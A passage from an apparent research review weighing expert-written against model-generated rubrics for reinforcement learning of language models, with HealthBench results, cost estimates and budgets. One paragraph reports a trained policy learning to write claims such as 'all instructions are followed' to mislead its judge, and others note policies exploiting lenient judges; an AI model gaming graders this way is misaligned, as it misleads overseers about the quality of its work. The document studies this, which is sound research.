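This is the most favourable result for generated rubrics so far, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. The physicians' rubrics stayed the same throughout training, while the generated ones changed at every step and each reward was averaged over several of them. Physicians' rubrics might have improved just as much if they had been updated, since the human rubrics improved when o3-mini added criteria. Rewarding a rubric for spreading out scores is also risky, because a criterion about length could spread them very well.

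*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rubrics from several sources and kept everything else the same. One source was the training sets' own evaluation criteria, which match how the paper tests its policies. The others were GPT-5, Gemini and a bootstrapping method that produces new rubrics in three steps. Gemini's rubrics did best on LocalSearch (40.0) and GPQA (57.3), and the bootstrapped rubrics from the third step did best on MMLU-Pro (78.0) and MMLU (85.3). The datasets' own criteria did not do best on any of these four tests. But experts did not necessarily write those criteria, and some of the differences are tiny, such as the 0.3 points on GPQA between Gemini's rubrics and those from the first bootstrapping step (57.0).

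A third comparison tests how specific the criteria need to be. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's physicians and condensed them into 29 reusable ones. For each conversation, a model picks the relevant criteria and the judge applies only those. The resulting policies performed competitively with policies trained on the rubrics physicians wrote for individual conversations, even though the tests used physicians' rubrics. Details specific to each conversation may therefore matter less than they seem to, although four fixed criteria were too few for Gunjal's team. However, the selected criteria were also in the policy's prompt during training, which complicates the comparison.

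### Experiments that tested only one kind of rubric

People often cite other training results in arguments about expert-written and model-written rubrics, even though those results don't compare the two. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with expert-written rubrics. On held-out tasks, the average share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size without this training. It also improved on two outside benchmarks, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

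These figures come from one run with one random seed, but a gain of 15.5 points is too large to dismiss as noise. It shows that expert rubrics work, but not that they work better than generated ones, because nobody trained the same model on generated rubrics for the same tasks. RIFL, an earlier method that used generated rubrics, gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, compared with 8.4 here. The paper calls this comparison "suggestive rather than controlled" because the base models and training methods were different.

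The paper also cites the 27-point gap on RubricBench as a reason expert rubrics might train policies more efficiently. This assumes that a gap in judging carries over to training, which is the point in doubt.

The same paper describes the strongest policy in any of these experiments, GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters. It was trained on expert-written rubrics in CoreCraft, a simulated company where it had to use software tools. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it improved on three outside benchmarks. This experiment has no generated rubrics for comparison either.

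In contrast, Tkachenko and colleagues compared only generated rubrics. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from either Rubricon or RRD, and tested the policies on 500 others. Under the physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon policy scored 73.9% and the RRD policy 70.8%, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). When two other judges rescored the same responses, the differences were 2.7 and 3.5 points, so the result doesn't depend on the judge used in training.

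Both generators had HealthBench's human-written answers as examples, so both sets of rubrics were made with expert help. The team also used physicians' rubrics in earlier training runs to find good settings, but doesn't report scores for those runs. Those scores could have supplied the missing comparison with a stronger policy than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Who benefits from these results?

Researchers employed or hosted by Scale AI made both direct comparisons, the one by Gunjal and colleagues and the one in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Scale sells data written by human experts, as do Surge AI and Handshake AI, where Tkachenko and colleagues work. All three companies stand to gain if customers believe that expert rubrics are worth paying for.

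That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the seven wins out of nine and about Surge AI's case for expert rubrics. It makes the near-tie on HealthBench somewhat more credible, since a company that sells expert data had little to gain from that result. The paper reporting the near-tie still stresses that expert guidance is crucial, which fits both the data and the company's business. The two Scale papers share some authors, a generator (o3-mini) and a family of policies, so they are not fully independent evidence.

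Researchers who invent a generator have the opposite incentive. *EvoRubrics* used the physicians' rubrics as a baseline for its new method to beat, and a team has less reason to find the best way to use a baseline than to improve its own method.

### Why a large gap in judging can become a small gap in training

The gap between generated and human rubrics is smaller in the Online Rubrics experiment (2 points) than on RubricBench (27 points), but by less than those numbers suggest, because they are on different scales. On RubricBench, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Gemini-3-Flash's own rubrics gave 58.0% and human rubrics gave 85.3%, so the generated rubrics provided 23% of the human rubrics' advantage over guessing. In the Online Rubrics experiment, generated rubrics provided about 60% of the improvement from training.

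Yang and colleagues' work on RubricArmor gives a better idea of how much differences in judging accuracy affect the trained policy, because they used the same rubric generation methods to test both. After the tests on response pairs, they generated rubrics for 2,000 ordinary user requests and trained three policies on them. The last three columns show scores on BiGGen Bench.

| Source of rubrics | Accuracy on response pairs | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
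|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 63.2 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompt alone | 70.1% | 63.4 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| TICK | 71.0% | 63.8 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 63.3 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% | 64.4 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 65.2 | 72.1 | 78.7 |

Rubrics that judge better mostly train better too. But a 7-point range in judging accuracy became a range of only 1.4 to 3.2 points in the policies' scores, or between 0.2 and 0.5 points for each point of accuracy. A large judging gap would therefore produce a much smaller training gap even if nothing else were going on. It would not produce a tie, so other explanations are needed as well:

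| Possible explanation | Tested in training? |
|---|---|
| The generator saw a reference answer | Yes, in one experiment |
| Training prompts are less tricky than RubricBench's | No |
| Ranking errors average out over many groups of responses | No |
| The judge blurs the difference between rubrics | In part: different judges, but only with generated rubrics |
| The policies are too weak to benefit from better rubrics | In part: different policies, but only with generated rubrics |

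Reference answers may explain part of the difference between these results. RubricBench's generators worked without them, while the generated rubrics that matched physicians' on HealthBench were based on expert answers. Removing those answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, which directly supports this explanation. It can't be the only one, because even rubrics generated without references came within about 3 points of human ones in both direct comparisons.

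Most training prompts are probably easier than RubricBench's, which were chosen to be hard. For instance, the general prompts in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* were selected for safety, so a generator that fails to require refusals would have done little harm there. One could test whether the choice of prompts matters by training one policy on RubricBench's human rubrics and another on generated rubrics for the same prompts. If the second policy turned out worse, developers who use generated rubrics would need to worry about which prompts they train on.

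**Errors that average out.** A rubric doesn't have to rank every group of responses correctly. Suppose a rubric puts the better of two responses first with probability $p$, and each comparison pushes the policy one step toward the response it puts first. The average push toward the better response is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

For the RubricBench figures above, this is 0.71 with human rubrics and 0.16 with generated ones. The generated rubrics still push the policy in the right direction, but much more weakly. If their errors are random, the policy learns the same things more slowly, and a long enough training run might hide most of the difference. Systematic errors don't cancel out. When $p$ is below 0.5, as it was for generated rubrics on RubricBench's safety pairs, more training makes the policy worse.

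Some differences between rubrics also have no effect because a criterion that all or none of the responses in a group meet doesn't change their ranking. Researchers could check how often this happens by counting the criteria on which the responses differ, but none of these papers reports that count for human and generated rubrics.

The judge may have made the two kinds of rubric look more alike than they are in the HealthBench comparison. GPT-4o-mini gave each response a single rating after reading the rubric, so its own opinion of the response could fill gaps in a poor rubric or dilute a good one. In the Online Rubrics experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of separate verdicts, which leaves less room for the judge's opinion, and the human rubrics did better. This fits the explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The judge's opinion also can't have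 dominated the HealthBench ratings, since adding a rubric improved the policy by 8 points or more.

Errors in applying the criteria could have a similar effect, especially if experts write criteria that are harder to check. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on their generated medical rubrics with four different judges. The policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, a range about as large as the gap between physicians' and reference-free rubrics in the main comparison. The researchers did not also train on physicians' rubrics with each judge, so their results don't show whether a better judge widens that gap.

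Qwen2.5-7B earned only about a third of the points on HealthBench even after training. A policy this weak still misses basic requirements, which almost any sensible rubric will include. A stronger policy would already meet them, so its progress would depend on the subtler criteria where generated rubrics seem to be worst.

The results from Yang and colleagues neither support nor refute this. Before training, Qwen3-4B was the strongest of their three policies and Qwen2.5-3B the weakest. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, RubricArmor led rubrics written from the prompt alone by 6.2 points for the weakest policy and 0.7 for the strongest. On Arena-Hard, corrected for style, it led by only 1.1 points for the weakest policy and 3.2 for the strongest. Even the strongest of these policies is very small by current standards, so the near-tie on HealthBench may not hold for the models that developers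 most want to improve.

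## How much expert input is enough?

A developer who can't afford to have a physician write a rubric for every prompt can ask experts for a smaller amount of material and have a rubric generator apply it to thousands of prompts. The experts might provide example rubrics, a fixed list of things to check or training data for the generator, or they might correct its drafts. Policies have improved when generators had this help. But examples written by other models, and criteria that a model adds during training, have produced similar improvements, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from expertise.

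### Retrieving rubrics for similar prompts

Dhole's method, RubricRAG, needs a collection of prompts that already have expert rubrics. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new prompt, the method finds the 20 nearest prompts in the collection and gives them to the generator along with their rubrics.

Of the methods in Dhole's comparison, retrieving 20 similar examples and turning off the generator's thinking mode produced the rubrics closest to physicians' own. Turning thinking off helped more than retrieval did. With thinking on, replacing 20 random examples with similar ones raised the correlation with physicians' scores from 0.466 to 0.495. Turning thinking off then raised it to 0.545.

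Retrieval also led to fewer omissions but more repetition. The share of the physicians' criteria with no close counterpart in the generated rubric fell from 56% without examples to 41% with retrieval, while the share of criterion pairs that nearly duplicate each other rose from 13% to 17%. In the rubric written with retrieval for the woman in labour at a rural health post, one criterion adds 10 points for urging transfer to a better-equipped hospital, and another subtracts 10 for failing to urge it. The positive criteria add up to 57 points, so a response that omits this advice loses 20 points, or 35% of the maximum. Only one criterion in this rubric penalizes good behaviour, compared with five in the version written without examples.

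Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, use retrieval to make rubrics for training. Their examples, or *seeds*, are physicians' rubrics for about 4,000 HealthBench conversations. They generate rubrics for 2,082 medical conversations from other sources as follows:

1. An embedding model finds the 10 seed conversations most similar to the new one. The generator receives the closest three with their full rubrics.
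2. A second search finds the 50 individual criteria most similar to the new conversation, and another model picks the 15 most relevant.
3. The generator, DeepSeek-R1, writes between 5 and 25 new criteria, each worth from −10 to 10 points. Its instructions forbid copying the examples.

The second search can find a useful criterion in a conversation that is otherwise quite different. For the warfarin question, the first search might return other questions about painkillers, while the second might return a physician's criterion about signs of internal bleeding, written for a patient with an ulcer.

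The team also tested filters. The starting policy answers each prompt eight times, and a judge checks all the answers. If $c_j(y_i)$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for answer $i$, the criterion's pass rate is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} c_j(y_i)$$

One filter removes criteria whose pass rate reaches a threshold, such as 0.75, because they barely distinguish between answers. The strictest criterion filter reduced 25,020 criteria to 10,055. Another filter removes prompts on which the policy already does well.

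Filtering saved computation but did not improve the policy. The score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, was 20.2 with no filter and between 17.9 and 19.9 with the criterion filters. It fell to 14.5 when the team kept only the hardest third of the prompts, though that run was also shorter. Like Rubricon's pruning, filtering can also remove a criterion that would become useful later. If seven of the eight early answers to the warfarin question warn about bleeding, the filter removes the criterion for that warning, and the policy could later drop the warning without losing reward.

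### Do the seeds have to come from people?

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested how much the physicians' seeds matter by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on rubrics made with different seeds. The model scored 7.22 on HealthBench-Hard before training.

| Seeds given to the generator | Training steps | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (one model writes the rubrics directly) | 200 | 10.69 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 200 | 17.89 |
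| Physicians' rubrics | 140 | 15.34 |
| Rubrics by several models | 140 | 14.11 |
| Rubrics by several models, with contrastive filtering | 140 | 15.60 |

For the last row, four models write the seeds, another model summarizes them, and pairwise comparisons filter the results.

The policy improved about three times as much with physicians' seeds as with no seeds. Without seeds, the generator tended to reuse generic criteria, such as one about asking how long the symptoms have lasted, which appeared word for word in many conversations. This reuse can't fully explain the difference, because only 1.29% of the criteria generated without seeds had a near-duplicate in another conversation, compared with 0.08% with retrieval.

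The seeds that models wrote worked about as well as the physicians'. When the team compared an earlier trained policy with the untrained one on 200 conversations, the 95% margin on the difference was about ±4.2 points. On 1,000 conversations, it would shrink to about

$$4.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{200}{1000}} \approx 1.9$$

The three scores at 140 steps are within 1.5 points of each other, which is too close to rank them from this experiment. The 7.2-point gap between physicians' seeds and no seeds is much too large to be noise of this kind. Even the unfiltered model-written seeds gave a higher score after 140 steps than no seeds did after 200. Having relevant examples therefore seems to matter more than who wrote them.

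The filtered pipeline needed about 80 times as much computation as reusing the HealthBench seeds, but this comparison leaves out what the physicians' work on those seeds originally cost. The comparison is useful to a developer who already has a library of expert rubrics, but not to one who would have to commission it.

The choice of generator mattered about as much as the seeds. In separate runs using physicians' seeds, the policy scored 20.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics, 20.2 with DeepSeek-R1's, 17.5 with GPT-OSS-120B's and 12.3 with GPT-5-Chat's. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat tended not to include criteria for dangerous mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a suspected stomach bleed. Expert examples apparently can't make up for a generator that doesn't follow them.

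This experiment varies the source of the seeds but not their number, so it doesn't show whether 40 or 400 rubrics would have been enough. Dhole's results weakly suggest that a small collection can help. On a benchmark of 101 research questions, similar examples again produced rubrics slightly closer to the human ones than random examples did (0.523 against 0.501).

A fixed set of seeds can also serve many more prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues increased the training conversations from about 2,000 to 8,000 and then 28,000 without adding expert rubrics. The HealthBench-Hard score, now judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 27.5 to 33.6 and then 37.3. Training on the same prompts with 40, 400 and 4,000 seeds would show how many expert rubrics are needed.

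### A framework of fifty criteria

In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked experts what is worth checking across a whole field, instead of asking them to write rubrics for particular prompts. Practising physicians wrote 50 medical criteria, grouped into 10 capabilities such as handling uncertainty. Doctoral students wrote 103 criteria for mathematics.

For each prompt, a model selects the relevant framework criteria and weights them. Several "analyst" models then analyze the prompt separately, and another model combines their analyses into concrete criteria. An "auditor" model looks for criteria that overlap, are vague or focus on surface features, and a "refiner" model corrects these problems. On a sample of 5,000 mathematics questions, auditing and refining changed 93% of the rubrics and reduced the average number of criteria per rubric from 4.8 to 4.1.

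The medical framework includes risk warnings, advice on when to seek urgent care, alternative treatments and adapting to the audience. These correspond to the four criteria in the invented warfarin rubric, including the danger signs whose omission reversed the ranking. A generator with this framework would therefore be less likely to omit those signs. The framework lists only topics, though, so a generator given the entry for correct medication and dosage still has to supply the right dose. The model that selects criteria is also not allowed to add its own, so a topic the physicians forgot could be missing from every rubric.

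The team trained Qwen3-8B on different rubrics and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.4 | 23.3 |
| Five generic criteria | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| Prompt-specific, without the framework | 47.3 | 33.0 |
| With the framework, before auditing | 48.2 | 36.7 |
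| With the framework, after auditing | 50.5 | 41.6 |

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the 3.3-point gap on HealthBench between the third and fifth rows to the expert framework, but the rubrics in the third row came from other datasets and had not been audited in the same way. The framework's lead was only 0.9 points before models audited its rubrics. The margin of error from InfiMed-ORBIT, scaled to 500 conversations, is about ±2.7 points, so the separate contributions of the framework and the auditing are unclear. Each run also used only one random seed.

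The medical rubrics in the third row also drew on expertise. They came from LiveMedBench, whose generator turned a physician's advice about each case into criteria. Yet 50 general criteria, together with auditing, did at least as well as rubrics based on advice about each case. Auditing the LiveMedBench rubrics in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

### Finding out what went wrong

Experts also have a role after they have written the framework. They score sample responses on each criterion, compare their scores with the judge's, and decide what is at fault. The APTER paper illustrates this with four mathematics problems:

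- **The response is wrong.** An $80 jacket is reduced by 25%, and then 8% tax is added. The response gives $68 instead of $64.80. The judge and the expert both give it zero.
- **The judge is wrong.** A response solves 2(*x* − 3) = 10 correctly by dividing both sides by 2. The judge deducts points because it didn't expand the brackets first, and the expert restores them.
- **The rubric is wrong.** The task is to prove that if *n*² is even, *n* is even. The response only checks three examples, but the rubric asks for examples, so the judge gives full marks. The expert gives zero and marks the rubric for rewriting.
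- **One criterion is wrong.** A correct answer about scaling a recipe loses points because a criterion demands at least three calculation steps. The expert replaces it with a requirement for enough working to check the answer.

If the fault is in the framework, correcting it once improves every later rubric that uses that criterion, which is an advantage over editing rubrics one at a time. But these four cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common each fault is or how much the corrections improve a policy.

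### Training the generator on expert rubrics

Experts' rubrics can also serve as training data for the generator. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert-written rubrics. On unseen prompts, the generator's F1 score for agreement with the experts' criteria rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

This is far above the roughly 0.5 for physicians' rubrics on HealthBench, probably because the prompts are easier to turn into criteria. They were designed to test instruction following, so they state most of their requirements. In one example, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with headings in a particular format, and the expert's criteria mostly repeat these instructions. The generator produced many of these criteria even before fine-tuning.

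Fine-tuning helped less with medical rubrics, which depend more on unstated requirements. Dhole fine-tuned a generator on physicians' rubrics and got a correlation of 0.457 with their scores, slightly below the 0.466 from putting 20 random examples in the prompt. A version trained with reinforcement learning to imitate physicians' rubrics reached 0.331, below the 0.426 with no training or examples.

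He and colleagues used their generator's rubrics to train a policy, also starting from Llama 4 Maverick. The trained policy met every criterion on 58.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4%, and its score on MultiChallenge, another benchmark, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. They did not train a policy on rubrics from the original generator, so it is unclear how much the expert training data contributed.

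Other parts of the system also mattered. The 6.7-point gain came from an all-or-nothing reward, and the gain with partial credit was only 2.2 points. All-or-nothing rewards suit this test, which also gives no partial credit, and the starting policy already met every criterion on about half of the prompts. The team had also fine-tuned the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with the experts from 0.515 to 0.728.

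The smallest human contribution was two criteria that He and colleagues added to every rubric. In early experiments, the policy learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed" that misled the judge. The criteria required a response to be free of such text and not to be cut off at the end, and the team reports that this solved the problem. Writing them took almost no time, but someone had to read the policy's answers and notice the problem.

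### Adding criteria to expert rubrics

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* found that human rubrics worked better after a model added criteria to them, but it left open whether generated rubrics would improve as much. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of rubric in *EvoRubric*, a different project from *EvoRubrics*.

Their policy also generates rubric criteria. For each prompt, it writes eight answers and then four sets of new criteria that go beyond a fixed base rubric. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. For writing criteria, the policy earns a higher reward when its criteria separate the eight answers and when the four sets rank those answers alike. The method keeps up to 10 of the added criteria for the next time the same prompt comes up.

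These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 34.19.

| Author of the base rubrics | Base rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 38.89 | 45.13 |
| Experts | 41.83 | 44.64 |

Expert rubrics were 2.9 points better than the model's when the rubrics stayed fixed. Adding criteria improved both kinds, but it improved the model's rubrics twice as much. This narrowed the gap to 0.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.7).

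This is the best evidence that a good procedure can replace expert rubrics, at least for a small policy on this test. Unlike experts writing in advance, the generator sees the policy's current answers, and it may find the missing requirements by comparing them. But the procedure would not catch a requirement that both the policy and the generator overlook. Expert rubrics might still help there without changing the average score much.

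### Do these policies learn medicine or the test?

Physicians from the same project wrote the ORBIT seeds and the test. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the HealthBench-Hard conversations out of the seeds and found very few near-duplicate prompts, but many of the rubrics have similar wording. They therefore describe their result as generalization to new prompts "within a common rubric framework", not to new kinds of rubrics.

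With 2,000 training conversations, the policy's completeness score rose from 0.8 to 38.1, and its context awareness score rose from 0 to 16.8. Accuracy rose only from 24.1 to 31.8, and communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. During training without a filter, the average answer grew from about 560 to about 2,300 tokens. The policy mainly learned to include more of what HealthBench's physicians ask for.

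Some of those things are good medical practice. When a new mother described severe daily mood swings, the trained policy advised emergency help if she had thoughts of harming herself or others, and the original model did not. The seed experiment is also evidence against the policy having learned only the test's style, since seeds written by models worked as well as those written by HealthBench's physicians. However, the generator's standard instructions list HealthBench's five labels as aspects to cover, so some of that style could reach the policy even without seeds.

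APTER's framework is similarly connected to the test, as nine of its ten medical capabilities closely match a label or theme in HealthBench, such as emergency referrals or handling health data. This may only mean that two groups of physicians value the same things. After training with the full method, three policies gained between 15 and 18 points on HealthBench but less than 1 point on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. On MedQA, another such exam, they gained 0.1, 1.4 and 7.2 points. These results suggest that the policies mostly learned to use knowledge they already had. The HealthBench gains may still have value, because exams don't measure whether an answer gives useful advice.

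When Guan and colleagues removed the frozen model that checks new criteria, the share of added criteria that human annotators considered invalid rose from 5% to 39%. The policy's HealthBench score fell by only 2 points, to 43.13, still far above the untrained model's. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, its score fell from 53.75 to 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. Training on bad criteria can thus raise a policy's HealthBench score while lowering its score on another medical test. Anyone using HealthBench's rubrics as seeds should also evaluate the policy on a test by different authors.

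### Do experts who edit drafts notice what is missing?

Reviewers accept most criteria, whether a model or an expert wrote them. A physician judged 90.7% of 686 criteria from the ORBIT generator to be clinically meaningful, and annotators judged 94.9% of 157 criteria that EvoRubric added to be valid. PRBench's experts approved a similar share of each other's criteria.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a rubric is complete, since a physician could correctly approve every line of a warfarin rubric that omits the danger signs. The accepted criteria may also be less useful than the rate suggests. Only 75% of the criteria EvoRubric added were both valid and different from the rest of the rubric.

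The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench doesn't settle this either, because other physicians had already decided what each rubric should cover. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Surge AI's experts avoid the problem by writing the criteria themselves, although they read several models' responses first.

A simple experiment could measure how well experts edit draft rubrics. Researchers could delete one important criterion from each of a few hundred expert rubrics, give these to other experts as drafts, and count how often they restore the missing criterion. Half of the experts could list the three things a good answer most needs before seeing the draft. If that group restored many more of the missing criteria, developers could get much of the benefit of expert writing by asking for such a list before showing the draft.

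## What does each kind of rubric cost, and when is expert writing worth it?

An expert-written rubric usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a generated one costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Both kinds also need a judge during training, which is usually a small expense. Because expert rubrics cost so much more, the choice usually depends less on exact prices than on how much expert knowledge a project needs and whether it can get that knowledge more cheaply.

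### Experts' time

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human labour to produce 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria for testing research agents. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion. One person wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second worked on them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. They had strong backgrounds in science or engineering but were not specialists in each prompt's subject.

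For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had 172 bankers spend over 5,700 hours on 100 tasks, such as building a financial model in Excel. At least four bankers worked on each task. That is about 57 hours per task, but only about 23 minutes per criterion, because the rubrics average 150 criteria.

Both totals overstate the time it takes to write a rubric alone, since they include writing the prompts. The bankers' total also includes doing the tasks and grading models' work. Both datasets come from companies that sell expert labour, which have little reason to make it look quick. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether models can replicate AI research papers, gives a similar figure of "many tens of hours" per rubric. Two engineers draft each rubric, and one of the replicated paper's authors then checks it.

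Model-written drafts might reduce these hours, but teams disagree about using them. Sharma's team allowed none, because reviewers may anchor on what a draft already contains. Lau's bankers struggled to agree on criteria and wrote inconsistent rubrics for similar tasks, so the team eventually gave them model-written drafts, target weights and templates with blanks for key values. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts each rubric from an expert's answer, experts develop it into detailed criteria, and another expert reviews the result. Some rubrics that people call expert-written therefore began as model drafts.

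Letting a model rewrite finished criteria seems to be a bad idea. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the wording of their criteria, the judges' agreement with human graders fell by 15 to 20 points. The graders had presumably used the original wording, so part of the drop may have occurred because the expansion changed what the criteria required. That would still be a poor outcome, since each criterion took an hour to write.

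Pay varies even more than hours. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the typical advertised rate for law, medicine and finance work on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. A more ordinary listing, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 for designing and reviewing benchmarks. A developer who hires through a platform usually also pays its fee.

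### Generating a rubric

A single draft of a rubric takes one call to a model. If the call uses 5,000 tokens, including the instructions, any reference answer and the model's reasoning, and tokens cost $10 per million, the rubric costs 5 cents. The $10 price is an assumption, and it is probably high for many models. Rao and Callison-Burch's sample grading run with a cheap model used 124,000 tokens and cost 9 cents, or about $0.73 per million.

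Rubricon, the multi-stage method of Tkachenko and colleagues, needs far more calls. Writing the sample responses, the five drafts and the later additions might take 30 calls, or $1.50 at the same price. Most of the cost comes from judging. On HealthBench, the five drafts contain about 90 criteria, and the judge checks each one against eight responses three times, for roughly 2,160 verdicts. Criteria added later bring this to about 2,400. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, judging costs about $2.40, which brings the total for the rubric to about $4.

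Making the rubrics this way can take more judging than training on them does. Tkachenko's team trained on 1,204 prompts for eight passes, with eight responses per prompt and about 23 criteria per rubric, which required about 1.8 million verdicts. Making those rubrics required about 2.9 million, by the estimate above.

### Judging the responses

Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging in a small training run of 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. With an average of 7.4 criteria per response, that comes to about 95,000 verdicts at roughly a hundredth of a cent each. This may be unusually cheap. The same judge cost about five times as much per verdict on students' chemistry answers of about 120 words, although caching of repeated text may explain some of the difference. A tenth of a cent per verdict is a safer assumption for answers of ordinary length.

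Long responses cost much more to grade, especially if the judge rereads the whole response for each criterion. Research reports by Gemini's agent averaged about 12,000 tokens in Sharma's tests, so a judge that checks 26 criteria separately must read more than 300,000 tokens per report. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded 65 such reports on about 14 criteria each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 94 cents per report and Gemini 3 Flash cost 15 cents. Grading 40,000 reports in a training run would cost about $38,000 with the first judge and $6,000 with the second. Asking for all the verdicts in one call would save most of that money, but the verdicts might then influence one another.

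Gemini, the cheaper judge, was also more lenient than Claude. When the two disagreed, Gemini was the one that gave credit three-quarters of the time. Policies learn to exploit undeserved credit, so it may be worth paying for a better judge before paying for any expert rubrics.

Judging costs also depend on who wrote the rubric, because generated rubrics tend to be longer. Rubricon's rubrics average 23 criteria on HealthBench and 39 on PRBench, compared with 15 and 17 for the experts' rubrics on the same prompts. Saving money on generation may make judging more expensive. Tkachenko and colleagues tested a simple alternative to Rubricon, pooling all five drafts without removing anything. The pooled rubrics agreed with expert rankings better than a single draft did (a correlation of 0.402 against 0.364), though less well than Rubricon's (0.428). But they averaged 103 criteria, compared with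 Rubricon's 32. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, judging 40,000 responses would cost about $4,100 with the pooled rubrics and $1,300 with Rubricon's. Counting both generation and judging, pooling would be slightly cheaper for one training run and more expensive for two.

### A budget for 1,000 prompts

The budget below compares four plans, with two versions of the one that uses no experts. It rests on these assumptions:

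- The prompts already exist, and each rubric has 20 criteria.
- Experts earn $100 an hour, with no platform fee.
- An expert rubric takes 8 hours to write and review, which is about the bankers' rate of 23 minutes per criterion.
- An expert answer takes one hour to write and check.
- In the plan with seeds, experts write 300 of the rubrics, and a generator uses them as examples when it writes the other 700.
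- Training makes five passes through the prompts with eight responses each. This gives 40,000 responses and 800,000 verdicts.

| Plan | Expert hours | Expert pay | Generation | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rubrics expert-written | 8,000 | $800,000 | – | $800 | $800,800 |
| 300 expert seeds | 2,400 | $240,000 | $35 | $800 | $240,835 |
| Expert answers, generated rubrics | 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | $800 | $100,850 |
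| No experts, multi-stage method | 0 | – | $4,000 | $800 | $4,800 |
| No experts, single drafts | 0 | – | $50 | $800 | $850 |

These totals leave out the cost of running and updating the policy, which is similar for every plan. To see which assumption matters most, one can change them one at a time in the first plan:

| Assumption | Range | Total for the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per expert rubric | 3 to 28 | $0.3 million to $2.8 million |
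| Hourly pay | $24 to $300 | $0.2 million to $2.4 million |
| Price per verdict | 0.01 to 1 cent | $800,080 to $808,000 |

The total cost depends most on the hours spent per rubric, followed closely by experts' pay. The upper figure for hours comes from *ResearchRubrics*, and the lower one is a guess for short, simple prompts. Model prices have little effect on the total for any plan that pays experts for every prompt. Even a judge that cost ten times as much would add less than 1% to the cost of the first plan.

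Which of the two middle plans is cheaper depends on the number of prompts. Experts write the seeds only once, but each new prompt needs its own answer. Under these assumptions, the two plans cost about the same with 300 seeds and 2,400 prompts, and the seed plan is cheaper with more prompts. With 100 seeds, it is already cheaper at 1,000 prompts.

Expert answers are also cheap only if the task is quick. The banking tasks took people 5 hours on average and up to 21, so 1,000 such answers would cost $500,000. But answering took only about 9% of the 57 hours the bankers spent on each task, so a developer avoids most of the labour if a generator can extract most of what matters from the finished work.

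### When to pay for expert rubrics

For a small policy and ordinary prompts, the case for expert rubrics is weak. One expert rubric costs $800, enough to buy 16,000 single drafts. InfiMed-ORBIT's policy improved with extra prompts and no new expert rubrics, and on HealthBench, rubrics generated from expert answers trained a policy about as well as physicians' rubrics did. A developer who already has good answers, such as physicians' replies or published solutions, can therefore use the third plan for little more than the last plan costs.

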